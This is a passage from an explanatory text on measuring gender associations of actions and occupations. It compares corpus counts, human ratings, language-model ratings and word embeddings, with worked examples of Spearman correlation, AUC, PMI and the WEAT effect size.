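The researchers also listed the ten actions closest to zero in each corpus. On Twitter these included "buy cheese", "chew food" and "lose track time", and in ukWaC "sell magazine" and "build nuclear weapon". An action can score near zero because it is evenly balanced or because it is rare. If one man and one woman mention an action, it scores less than 0.1. An action with 10,000 mentions would score that close to zero only if the men's count were within about five of the expected 4,700. "Build nuclear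 weapon" may be on the list only because few web pages name the person building one.

No phrase appears in the top ten for the same gender in both corpora. Across the rated actions, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.19, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean unrelated orders. Because the two scores measure different things, low agreement doesn't show that either corpus is wrong.

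### Asking people

To find out what people expected, Herdağdelen and Baroni took a random sample of 702 actions that had appeared on Twitter and posted them on Crowdflower, a site that paid people to do small online tasks. Raters could call a phrase typically feminine (−2), slightly feminine (−1), neutral (0), slightly masculine (1) or typically masculine (2). They could also say it was meaningless or not a verb phrase.

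The researchers dropped 97 phrases with fewer than five ratings, which left 605. They then dropped another 164 that most raters had called meaningless. The remaining 441 actions have a human rating, the average of the answers each received. In all, 112 people took part, and each rated at least 18 phrases. Some of the results:

| Action | Human rating |
|---|---|
| become nurse | −2.00 |
| make doll | −2.00 |
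| get assistance | −1.33 |
| feel cold | −1.20 |
| pick berry | −0.60 |
| resolve problem | 0.00 |
| join circus | 0.33 |
| try solve problem | 1.00 |
| enjoy power | 1.29 |
| catch football | 2.00 |
| want woman | 2.00 |

"Become nurse" averaged −2.00, which means that everyone who rated it chose "typically feminine". The ratings for actions in the middle look less dependable. "Resolve problem" was rated exactly neutral while "try solve problem" scored 1.00, though trying to solve a problem doesn't seem more masculine than resolving one. With only five raters, one person switching from "neutral" to "typically masculine" moves the average by 0.4.

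The researchers measured agreement by comparing each person's answer with the most common answer among the other raters. The two matched 44.29% of the time. Picking at random from six options would give 16.67%, so the raters shared some opinions, but the figure is hard to interpret. It covers all 605 phrases, so part of the agreement is about which phrases were meaningless. A disagreement between "slightly masculine" and "typically masculine" also counts as much as one between "typically feminine" and "typically masculine".

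Nobody recorded the raters' gender. If most of them were men, the ratings mostly reflect men's expectations. Like the counts, the ratings mix descriptive stereotypes with prescriptive ones.

### How well the counts matched the ratings

The main test was Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the sizes of the numbers. Suppose that five actions have the human ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, from most feminine to most masculine, and that the corpus scores rank the same actions 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. With $d$ as the difference between an action's two ranks and $k$ as the number of actions, the formula when there are no ties is

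$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

Here the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is $1-24/120=0.8$. Using ranks makes sense because human ratings stop at 2, while a corpus score has no fixed limit. However, ranking does not remove the effect of frequency, since a common action with a slight lean can still outrank a rarer one with a strong lean.

| Score | Actions covered | Spearman correlation |
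|---|---|---|
| ukWaC | 433 | 0.27 |
| Twitter | 441 | 0.28 |
| Average of the two | 433 | 0.33 |
| Only actions where both have the same sign | 231 | 0.47 |

All four correlations are too large to be explained by chance, but the first three are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is about 8% for Twitter and 11% for the average of the two corpora.

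The 0.47 in the paper's abstract applies only to the 231 actions, 52% of those rated, that lean the same way in both corpora. Selecting these actions doesn't require human ratings, so the same filter can also be applied to unrated actions. But it leaves almost half the actions without a label.

A second test used only the direction of people's ratings. It excluded the 61 actions that people rated exactly zero, leaving 380 rated masculine or feminine. The test measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen masculine action has a higher corpus score than a randomly chosen feminine one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

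Suppose that two masculine actions score 3.1 and 0.4 and two feminine ones score 1.2 and −2.0. There are four ways to pair a masculine action with a feminine one, and the masculine action scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Accuracy is the share of actions whose score has the right sign, which is also three out of four here. Adding 3 to every score would leave the AUC at 0.75, because the order would be the same. Accuracy would fall to 50%, because both feminine actions would have positive scores.

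| Score | Actions | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ukWaC | 375 | 0.64 | 61% |
| Twitter | 380 | 0.65 | 61% |
| Average of the two | 375 | 0.67 | 59% |
| Only actions where both have the same sign | 205 | 0.76 | 70% |

Averaging the corpora raised the AUC slightly but lowered accuracy, so the averaged scores ranked the actions slightly better, even though they had the wrong sign more often.

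The accuracy figures are also hard to judge, because the paper doesn't report how many of the actions people rated as masculine. If they rated 61% that way, a program that called every action masculine would do as well as either corpus, so the researchers' baseline of a coin toss, which would be right half the time, may be too low. The AUC doesn't have this problem, so it is the more reliable figure.

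The accuracy of averaging on the 170 actions where Twitter and ukWaC disagreed can also be estimated roughly from the published numbers. The average of the two scores had the right sign for about 221 of all 375 actions, including about 143 of the 205 where the corpora agreed. That leaves about 78 of the 170, or 46%, which is no better than chance. Each corpus alone was also right about half the time on these 170 actions, so there is no reason to trust one over the other.

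Herdağdelen and Baroni concluded that they could reliably label about 10,000 of the more than 20,000 actions, assuming the corpora agreed on half of them and the sample was representative. "Reliably" is too strong, because at 70% accuracy about three in ten of the masculine or feminine actions would get the wrong label. Raters also rejected as meaningless 27% of the phrases they judged, and no one has removed such phrases from the full list.

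Imperfect ratings, on the other hand, make any method look worse than it is. If another group of people would have given somewhat different averages, even a perfect measure of public opinion would have a correlation below 1 with the ratings. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of the variation in average ratings that comes from the actions themselves rather than from who happened to rate them. If the reliability were 0.6, for example, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.77. The researchers published no reliability figure, so it is impossible to tell how close 0.47 is to the maximum.

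### Later ratings

Larger and more careful sets of ratings now exist, though most cover single words. The best known in English is *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott et al., 2019), in which people rated words on nine scales, including how strongly each word is associated with male or female behaviour. *SocioLex-CZ* (Preininger, Brand et al., 2025) provides similar ratings for Czech and lists two other large collections, one of 2,373 English words and one of 24,000 Dutch words.

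The closest successor to the 2011 ratings is a Dutch set from *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun*, a study of how people read the word "his". The study needed activities that readers would see as male, female or neutral, so the researchers thought up 363, each with a verb and an object, such as brushing teeth, and had people rate them. Because the researchers chose phrases that might be stereotyped, the set should contain more clear cases and fewer oddities than a random sample from Open Mind Common Sense.

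| What people rated | Number of items | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| English actions, 2011 | 441 | 112, at least 5 per action |
| English words, Glasgow | 5,553 | about 33 per word |
| Dutch activities | 363 | 56, half of them men |
| Czech words, including 331 verbs | 2,999 | 1,254, three-quarters of them women |
| Names of jobs and social roles in Chinese, Finnish and Russian | 422 | 291 |
| English descriptions of people's appearance | 316 | 304, about 17 per description for each gender |

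The job and role names come from *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns* (Gabriel, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Raters estimated the proportion of men and women in each role, which is a more specific judgment than a gender association. A person could believe that most primary school teachers are women without considering teaching feminine, so these estimates can differ from Glasgow ratings.

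The later studies also show that ratings depend on who gives them. The Dutch researchers balanced men and women among their raters because earlier work had found that a rater's gender, like the direction of the scale, affects judgments of stereotypes. In *Stereotypically thinking*, a study of Polish and English nouns, people who saw themselves as neither especially masculine nor especially feminine rated stereotypically feminine nouns as more masculine than people whose self-image matched their gender did. The difference was 0.41 points, compared with a gap of 2.76 points between stereotypically masculine and feminine nouns. An effect of that size wouldn't change how a strongly stereotyped action such as nursing is classified, but it could easily change the classification of an action rated near zero, because in 2011 the sign of each rating decided whether an action counted as masculine or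 feminine.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) collected separate appearance ratings for women, men and non-binary people instead of using a single scale from feminine to masculine. One person judged how likely someone would be to say that a woman has, for example, a chiseled jawline, while other people answered the same question about a man or a non-binary person. Among descriptions that people had written for the study, those rated more likely for women tended to be rated less likely for men (a correlation of −0.61). Among descriptions taken from novels, those rated more likely for women tended to be rated more likely for men too (0.27). Asking separate questions about actions could show whether people expect a neutral action of both men and women or of neither.

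Researchers can also learn what people associate with each gender without asking about gender. In a word association test, a person sees a word and writes down the first words that come to mind. Du, Wu and Lan (2019), in *Exploring Human Gender Stereotypes with Word Association Test*, took 3.7 million such responses and linked each word to the words it had prompted. They started with ten pairs of gendered words, such as "he" and "she" or "uncle" and "aunt", and spread masculine and feminine weight from these words along the links until the amounts stopped changing. A word's score depends on how much of each it received. "Building", for example, got a masculine score through "tall", which people link with both buildings and men.

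These scores, based on people's associations, had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine various professions are, compared with 0.57 for scores from word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Du and colleagues also compared both sets of scores with the actual share of women in each occupation in the US census. There the two methods performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.58 or 0.59.

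Both figures for professions are higher than the 0.47 for actions, but the comparison isn't fair, because stereotypes about professions are unusually clear and Du and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves rather than their ranks.

### Language models as raters

A researcher can also ask a language model the rating question and compare its answers with people's. In an early test, *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) compared ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 with the Glasgow ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.39 for dominance (how much in control a word makes people feel) to 0.81 for concreteness.

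Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, gave eight models the same instructions as the Glasgow raters and told the models to reply with only a number. They calculated each model's rating as the average of the possible replies, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For example, if a model gave a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 4, 0.5 to 5 and 0.3 to 6, its rating would be 5.1. This average keeps information that a single reply would lose. The models' ratings matched people's less well on gender and dominance than on the other five Glasgow scales tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did best overall, but Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model from Google, also did well on gender.

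Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025) reported stronger results in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*. They tested four models on 390 words and 11 scales, including gender. For the three newer models, about half of the correlations were above 0.9, and the three weakest scales were arousal, dominance and humour. Unlike in the study by Conde and colleagues, each model rated words in lists of 78, repeating the task ten times with the words shuffled, and the researchers averaged the results. A list lets a model compare each word with others, much as people answering a survey can remember the previous question. But the two studies also used different words and mostly different models, so the lists may not explain the stronger results.

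Kello and colleagues think it unlikely that the models were just repeating the Glasgow ratings, which have been online for years. If they were, a high correlation would mean little. The models were invited to use decimals, but nearly all their replies were whole or half numbers, whereas the published averages have more decimal places. Single replies did not match the published figures, though averages of ten came close. The models also did worse on scales that are vague and on which people disagree more, which would be odd if they were copying. The argument from decimals is the weakest of these, because a model that had learned a published average only roughly might round it off.

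The most recent of these tests, by Wan and colleagues, covers descriptions of people's appearance. They tested 16 models. The best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an average correlation of 0.669 across the three genders, and the weakest was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 0.173. For comparison, the researchers calculated how well each human rater agreed with the average of the others. The models typically did about as well as an individual rater or better for descriptions of women and non-binary people, but less well for men.

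The models' ratings also clustered between 3 and 5, while people used the whole scale from 1 to 7. A correlation barely reflects this, because a model can put the descriptions in the right order while understating the differences between them. Versions of the open models trained to follow instructions generally gave ratings closer to people's than the base models did, but they were not consistently better at ordering the descriptions.

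Training on the ratings themselves helped more. The researchers trained OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on part of their data. Its scores for descriptions it hadn't seen had a correlation of 0.764 with human ratings.

Language models would probably match people's ratings of actions better than the 2011 counts did, although none of these tests used phrases like "become nurse". One disadvantage is that nobody can look up the sentences behind a model's rating, as they can with a count. The comparison would be easy to run on the 441 actions, but Herdağdelen and Baroni published their ratings online, so a model may have seen them in training. A fair test would need new ratings, preferably from more than five people per action, with a record of who they were.

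## Why text is not a record of what women and men do

People write about a tiny part of what they and others do, and that part isn't a representative sample. Counting who does what in millions of sentences is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether, for example, men resolve issues more often than women. A corpus score can still be right about behaviour when it disagrees with raters, because raters report what they expect.

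### What people leave out

In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They looked up some everyday events in Google's phrase counts, which cover about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

| Phrase | Times it appeared |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
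| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

If these counts were a record of behaviour, people would murder nearly four times as often as they breathe and would be late 15 times as often as they are on time.

Gordon and Van Durme could compare the web text with official figures for crashes. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006 and 83 plane crashes, even counting every event that damaged a plane. Motorcycle crashes were about 1,200 times as common, but the web text mentioned them less than half as often.

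Writers leave out what readers can already assume. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as a rule of conversation: give as much information as necessary and no more. Nobody writes about "the man with two legs". Writers also favour what people care about, so a report on a forest fire will mention the houses it destroyed but probably not the chipmunks it killed. A program that learns from such text can reach badly wrong conclusions. Lenat recalled that Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that time in its knowledge base were.

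Gordon and Van Durme suggest that a program could sometimes infer what is normal from what writers choose to mention. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, and "a blue pencil" suggests that most pencils are another colour. By the same logic, the phrase "male nurse" is evidence that people expect nurses to be women, but a simple count would record it as a link between nursing and men.

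### When a count points the wrong way

Text distorts a comparison between men and women when writers find a particular action more worth mentioning for one gender than for the other. Leaving things out doesn't distort the comparison if writers do it equally for both. If they mention one in every hundred hours of childcare, whoever provides it, the counts are small but the balance between men and women is right. Writing more about men in general also distorts it little, because the log odds ratio compares the gender balance for each action with the balance across all actions.

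Childcare is a plausible case. In *Beyond Time* (2025), a study of the mental load of running a household, the women in the sample spent an average of 2.49 hours a day on childcare and the men 1.59, so women did 61% of the total. (These figures come from the study's table; its text gives women nearly four hours.) Suppose people find it more notable when a father looks after his children, so writers mention 2% of men's hours and only 1% of women's (both percentages are invented).

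| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of childcare | 61,000 | 39,000 |
| Share of hours that someone writes about | 1% | 2% |
| Mentions | 610 | 780 |

Men did 39% of the childcare but get 56% of the mentions, so the text makes childcare look masculine. With $h$ for hours and $r$ for the share of hours that writers mention, the calculation is

$$\log\frac{m}{f}=\log\frac{h_m}{h_f}+\log\frac{r_m}{r_f}$$

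The real difference contributes −0.45 and the difference in reporting adds 0.69, which gives 0.25 after rounding. The sign flips whenever an hour of men's childcare is more than 1.6 times as likely to be mentioned as an hour of women's. Reversing the sign for housework would take a larger difference in reporting. The women in the sample did 2.55 hours of housework a day and the men 0.81, so an hour of men's housework would need to be more than 3.2 times as likely to be mentioned.

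Collecting more text doesn't fix this, because the text would still lean the opposite way from what people do. If the corpus mentions men and women equally often overall, these counts give a binomial score of 4.6. A corpus ten times as large would give 14.4, which is much stronger evidence of the same lean in the text.

Nobody appears to have compared text with time-use surveys of housework or childcare, so how often writers mention this work when it happens is unknown. Writers might mention mothers' childcare more readily than fathers', in which case a count of mentions would exaggerate the real difference.

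Age provides a real example of a reversal, though in images rather than text. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared online images of workers with the US census, which shows no systematic age difference between working men and women. In the sales, production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's images for jobs in those industries showed men as older. The same association appears in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, the more strongly a job or social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87).

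Accurate reports can be misleading when taken together. In photographs on the film site IMDb, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones, according to their published ages and the dates of the photographs. Every photograph could be genuine and correctly dated, because the difference comes from who becomes a celebrity and when people photograph them.

### Is a mismatch information or noise?

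Herdağdelen and Baroni found that scores from their two corpora often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.19. They suggested that many of the disagreements were informative, because one gender may talk about an action a lot while writers more often report the other gender doing it.

The paper's main example is "resolve issue". Men tweeted about it more, but web pages more often described women doing it, and raters called it slightly feminine. Women tweeted more about "come out", but web pages more often described men doing it, and raters called it slightly masculine. Tweets also differed from the raters' judgments for other actions. Men more often mentioned taking notes and getting assistance, which raters considered feminine, while women more often mentioned wanting revenge, which raters considered masculine.

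A simpler explanation is that many of these scores are close to zero and are positive or negative by chance. The published figures allow a rough test. Over all the masculine and feminine actions on which the corpora disagreed, each corpus matched the raters about half the time, as it would if the disagreements were due to chance. The raters did agree with ukWaC about both "resolve issue" and "come out". If they had agreed with it more generally, that would suggest that people's expectations follow what they read about others doing, and that Twitter reflected something different.

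Scores from the two corpora also had the same sign for only 231 of the 433 rated actions, or 53%. Unrelated scores would agree on about half, and chance could easily explain the extra 15 or so. The correlation of 0.19 is better evidence that the corpora have something in common, because it is too large to be due to chance with this many actions.

This doesn't prove that every mismatch is noise. Expectations might follow talk for some actions and reported behaviour for others, and the two could happen to balance. But that version of the theory would fit almost any result. The examples don't help it much, because among about 200 mismatches it is easy to find a few that seem to support it. Raters called "resolve issue" slightly feminine but "resolve problem" exactly neutral, though it is hard to see a real difference between them. Albums and films also "come out", so a woman tweeting about a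 new album would add to the women's count.

Twitter and ukWaC measure different things, but the individual mismatches between them look mostly like noise. Splitting each corpus randomly in half would test this better. If men really tweet more about resolving issues while web pages more often describe women doing it, both halves should usually show the same pattern.

### Words can also depart from beliefs

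A writer's choice of "he" or "she" may not match what the writer expects, even when the subject is one specific person. Von der Malsburg, Poppels and Levy tested this with 24,863 participants during the 2016 US presidential campaign (*Implicit gender bias in linguistic descriptions for expected events*, 2020). Some estimated each candidate's chance of winning. Others completed a passage about the next president, such as one that broke off after "one of the first things that". Each person did only one task, so the researchers compared group averages.

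For much of the campaign, people on average thought Hillary Clinton was more likely than not to win. Even so, those completing the passages wrote "she" far less often than "he". As confidence in a Clinton victory grew, they used "he" less, switching to "they" rather than "she". The researchers concluded that a habit of using "he" for anyone whose gender was uncertain could not fully explain the results.

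In Britain the following year, Theresa May was already prime minister and bookmakers put her chance of staying at well above 80%. Before the election, people used "she" for the next prime minister in 25% of references and "they" in 65%. After it, "she" rose to 47%. Hardly anyone wrote "he" either time, so the American reluctance to write "she" doesn't seem to apply equally to every female candidate. But in both countries, the share of "she" was well below the probability people gave to a woman winning, so counting pronouns would have understated that expectation.

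### Occupations and traits over a century

Even so, text follows some facts about the world fairly closely. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) measured how much closer each occupation's word was to female words than to male ones in an embedding trained on Google News, and compared these scores with women's share of each occupation in the United States in 2015. Women's share accounted for about half the variation in the scores ($r^2$ = 0.499). Occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women had scores close to zero.

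They repeated the comparison with embeddings trained on American text from each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The relationship was weaker, with an $r^2$ as low as 0.123 in some decades, but a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in every decade. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average score moved towards women as more women entered these occupations. However, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were still closer to the male words in every decade, so a researcher who read the scores directly as employment figures would have underestimated the number of women.

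Garg and colleagues also compared the embeddings with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people said whether 230 adjectives, such as "headstrong" and "fickle", suited men or women. The two were weakly related, with an $r^2$ as low as 0.095.

Occupations are probably a favourable case, because they are less subject to reporting bias. A newspaper that quotes a witness will often give her job, even an ordinary one, but it won't mention that she did the washing-up that morning. The good results for occupations therefore don't imply that text would be as accurate about chores.

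### Comparing countries

*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2019) tests whether differences in language between places match differences in women's position. The researchers trained a separate embedding on English tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries, each of the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. They then measured how strongly words on various themes were associated with women rather than men in each place.

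In countries where words about government were more closely associated with women, women tended to have more political power. This association accounted for 28% of the variation in an index of political empowerment and 16% of the variation in women's share of seats in parliament. None of the four sets of random words accounted for more than 9% of the variation in any statistic.

The strongest result came from the United States. In states where tweets associated words like "dangerous" and "toxic" more with women, women earned less relative to men, and this association accounted for 51% of the variation in the pay gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that men may assert dominance where they feel their masculinity is under threat, but a correlation between tweets and pay isn't enough to test that explanation.

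Some of these figures are probably too high. The researchers compared nine themes with 18 international statistics, which gave them 162 chances to find a match by coincidence. They also dropped words from each theme to improve the fit on a fifth of the countries, then measured the fit on all the countries, including that fifth. They used only English tweets, which in many countries come from an unrepresentative part of the population.

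The result most relevant to housework and childcare was weak. The gender lean of childcare words accounted for only 3% of the variation in women's labour force participation across countries, and 1% of the variation in a similar measure across US states. Tweets about children may be a poor indicator of who stays at home with them.

### Do larger language models correct for it?

"Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Early language models tended to reproduce this reporting bias. A 2021 study found that models of the time were no better than simple phrase counts at naming the usual colours of objects. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models. For objects with one typical colour, phrase counts gave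 the right answer 44% of the time, while the largest version of GPT-3 reached 82% after seeing five examples. As models grew very large, their answers moved closer to people's judgments but not to the phrase counts.

Size helped less in a more recent test. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from images and their captions. People rarely write in a caption that one object is to the left of another, or that something is absent. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one dataset of billions of images usefully described where things were. They tested 32 versions of one model and found that more data and more parameters did not improve how well it understood position or the order of events, and only slightly improved how well it understood negation.

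Asking people for the missing information worked better. People given ordinary instructions mentioned what was absent from an image in 2 of 100 captions. When the researchers specifically asked for this and other details, people mentioned it in 52. Open Mind Common Sense had taken much the same approach. Commercial models from 2024 did much better than the open ones on several of the tests, but the commercial developers hadn't published their training data, so it is unclear whether size or better data made the difference.

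None of these tests concerned gender, but other studies have compared the people that models invent with US labour statistics, and the errors go in different directions. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) covered 41 occupations and found that models exaggerated existing differences, putting too few women in mostly male jobs and too many in mostly female ones. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had ten models write stories about people in 106 occupations. All ten wrote fewer male characters than either the labour statistics or people's own stereotypes would suggest. In 35 occupations, at least 80% of the stories had a female character, while only five occupations were as heavily male.

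*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a similar surplus of women in stories about people in 15 occupations. The stories were written by OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes a copy from each stage of training. The share of female characters was higher than the share of women in labour statistics for the same jobs, except in the most male-dominated ones. The surplus was already present in the base model, which had learned only to predict text, and it grew during post-training, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. By the end, the odds of a female character were 3.1 times those in the base model, though carpenters and mechanics were still nearly always men.

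Reporting bias alone can't easily explain these results. In the examples used for the first stage of post-training, most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men, yet the model came to write a larger share of female characters. Training has changed how many women newer models write about, but the most male-dominated jobs have stayed male-dominated, so the models have not simply corrected the picture of the workforce that they learned from text.

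A model might still be able to give the correct figures. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) uses a coin toss to explain why the probability a model gives to the next word needn't match the probability of an event. If the text makes clear that the writer always reports the result, the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" should match the coin. Otherwise they also depend on which results people report. Similarly, a model that makes nearly every nurse in its stories a woman could give an accurate percentage when asked, because its training text may also include employment statistics.

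## How word embeddings learn gender associations, and how to measure them

A word embedding is much simpler than a language model because it represents each word with one list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. This makes it easier to see how "nurse" can end up closer to "she" than to "he" without anyone programming in that association.

### From counts to vectors

Suppose a tiny corpus gives these counts (all invented) of how often four job titles appear near four other words:

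| | "she" | "he" | "patient" | "engine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 9 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| phlebotomist | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| mechanic | 1 | 9 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| welder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Raw counts depend heavily on how common each word is, so the next step is to replace them with PMI. Of the 100 co-occurrences, 40 involve "nurse" and 10 involve "she", so we would expect four to involve both by chance. The table has nine, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 9/4, or 0.81. Researchers often replace negative values with zero because they tend to be noise. This also gives empty cells a value of zero instead of minus infinity.

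| | "she" | "he" | "patient" | "engine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| phlebotomist | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| mechanic | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| welder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |

The last step compresses the table. A standard method, singular value decomposition, finds a short list of numbers for each row and each column. Multiplying each number in a row's list by the matching number in a column's list, then adding the products, approximates the table entry where they meet, and the lists are those that reproduce the whole table as closely as possible. With two numbers per word, "nurse" becomes (0.95, 0), "phlebotomist" (0.79, 0) and "she" (0.50, 0). "Mechanic", "welder" and "he" get the same numbers in the opposite order, such as (0, 0.95) for "mechanic".

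Multiplying these lists gives 0.48 for "nurse" with "she" and 0.40 for "phlebotomist" with "she", although "phlebotomist" and "she" never appeared together. Two numbers per word can't capture that "she" appeared with one medical job and not the other, so both jobs become somewhat associated with "she". The word "phlebotomist" would still end up near "she" even if most phlebotomists in the corpus were men whose gender nobody mentioned.

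The popular program word2vec goes through the text without building a table, adjusting its vectors so that words found near each other get a high product and randomly chosen pairs get a low one. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) explains that, according to an earlier proof, this amounts to compressing a table of PMI values with a constant subtracted from each. GloVe, also widely used, in effect compresses a table of the logarithms of the counts.

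### Shared neighbours

A word embedding combines first-order co-occurrence, where two words appear together, and second-order co-occurrence, where they share neighbours. Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, illustrate the difference with the word "boat". It often appears near "dock", which is a first-order link. It may seldom appear near "ship", but the two words have many of the same neighbours, which is a second-order link. In the invented table, "nurse" has a first-order link to "she" and a second-order link to "phlebotomist" through "patient".

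Reporting bias makes counts of the phrase "male nurse" misleading, and second-order links might help with this. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse". Yet "nurse" was closer to "female" than to "male" in the embedding they studied, which they attributed to second-order information.

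That explanation is plausible, but the example doesn't prove it. Writers who sometimes say "male nurse" may still write "she" near "nurse" far more often than "he", and a direct count of pronouns would show this too.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured gender with a line through the embedding. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" leaves, roughly, whatever distinguishes the two words. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a gender direction $g$, and a word's score is its cosine similarity with $g$:

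$$g=\frac{\vec{he}-\vec{she}}{\lVert\vec{he}-\vec{she}\rVert},\qquad \text{score}(w)=\cos(\vec w,g)$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted "he" from "she" instead, so their positive scores were feminine. If every word vector has length 1, the score is also the word's projection, or how far it extends along the line. For example, if "he" is (0.6, 0.8) and "she" is (−0.6, 0.8), the difference is (1.2, 0) and the gender direction is (1, 0), so a word's score is the first of its two numbers.

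A single pair of words can be misleading. "Man" can also mean people in general, and it appears in exclamations like "oh man!" and as a verb in "man the station". The researchers therefore also took the differences for ten pairs, including "father" and "mother", "himself" and "herself", and "John" and "Mary". They then found the first principal component, the direction along which the ten differences vary most. This direction accounted for most of the variation, so it seems a reasonable summary of what the pairs have in common.

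"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" scored occupations along the line between "he" and "she" in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. The most feminine were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite, and the most masculine were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain. Ten people also judged whether each occupation was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. The Spearman correlation between the scores and these judgments was 0.51.

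The gender direction also affects how close other words are to each other. In the same embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Neither word refers to women, but both fall on the feminine side of the gender direction, which increases their similarity.

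### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapts the Implicit Association Test to compare word embeddings with people. In the original test, people sort words into categories by pressing keys. Most people are faster when, for example, men's names share a key with career words and women's names share one with family words, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. The adapted version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses cosine similarity instead of speed.

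It needs two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. The targets might be words for mathematics and the arts, and the attributes might be male and female words. Each target word gets a score for how much closer it is, on average, to $A$ than to $B$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

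The effect size is the difference between the two target sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std\,dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

With "he" and "she" as the only attribute words and the vectors from the earlier example, each score is 1.2 times the word's projection. Here are four invented target words:

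| Word | Projection on the gender direction | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| algebra | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| geometry | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| poetry | −0.40 | −0.48 |
| novel | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The mathematics words average 0.24 and the arts words −0.24, a difference of 0.48. The standard deviation is 0.306, so the effect size is 1.57. The largest possible value is 2. (Some researchers use the slightly larger sample standard deviation instead, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) does, and would get 1.36.)

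If every score were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.57, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A large effect size therefore means that the two sets of words are well separated, but both sets may be only weakly gendered. To measure how masculine "algebra" is, its projection or its own score is a better choice.

To test whether chance could explain a result, the researchers shuffle the target words between the two sets and count how often the shuffled sets give a larger difference than the original sets. Four words can be split into two labeled pairs in only six ways, so the invented example couldn't provide much evidence. Caliskan and colleagues used two sets of eight words for gender, and those sixteen words can be split in 12,870 ways.

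They tested a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. These are their three gender results, next to the results from earlier studies of people:

| Association | People | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Men's names with career, women's names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

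All three associations went in the same direction in the embedding as in people. Caliskan and colleagues stress that the sizes aren't comparable, because one column describes variation among people and the other variation among words. So the 1.81 is not evidence that the embedding was more stereotyped than the people.

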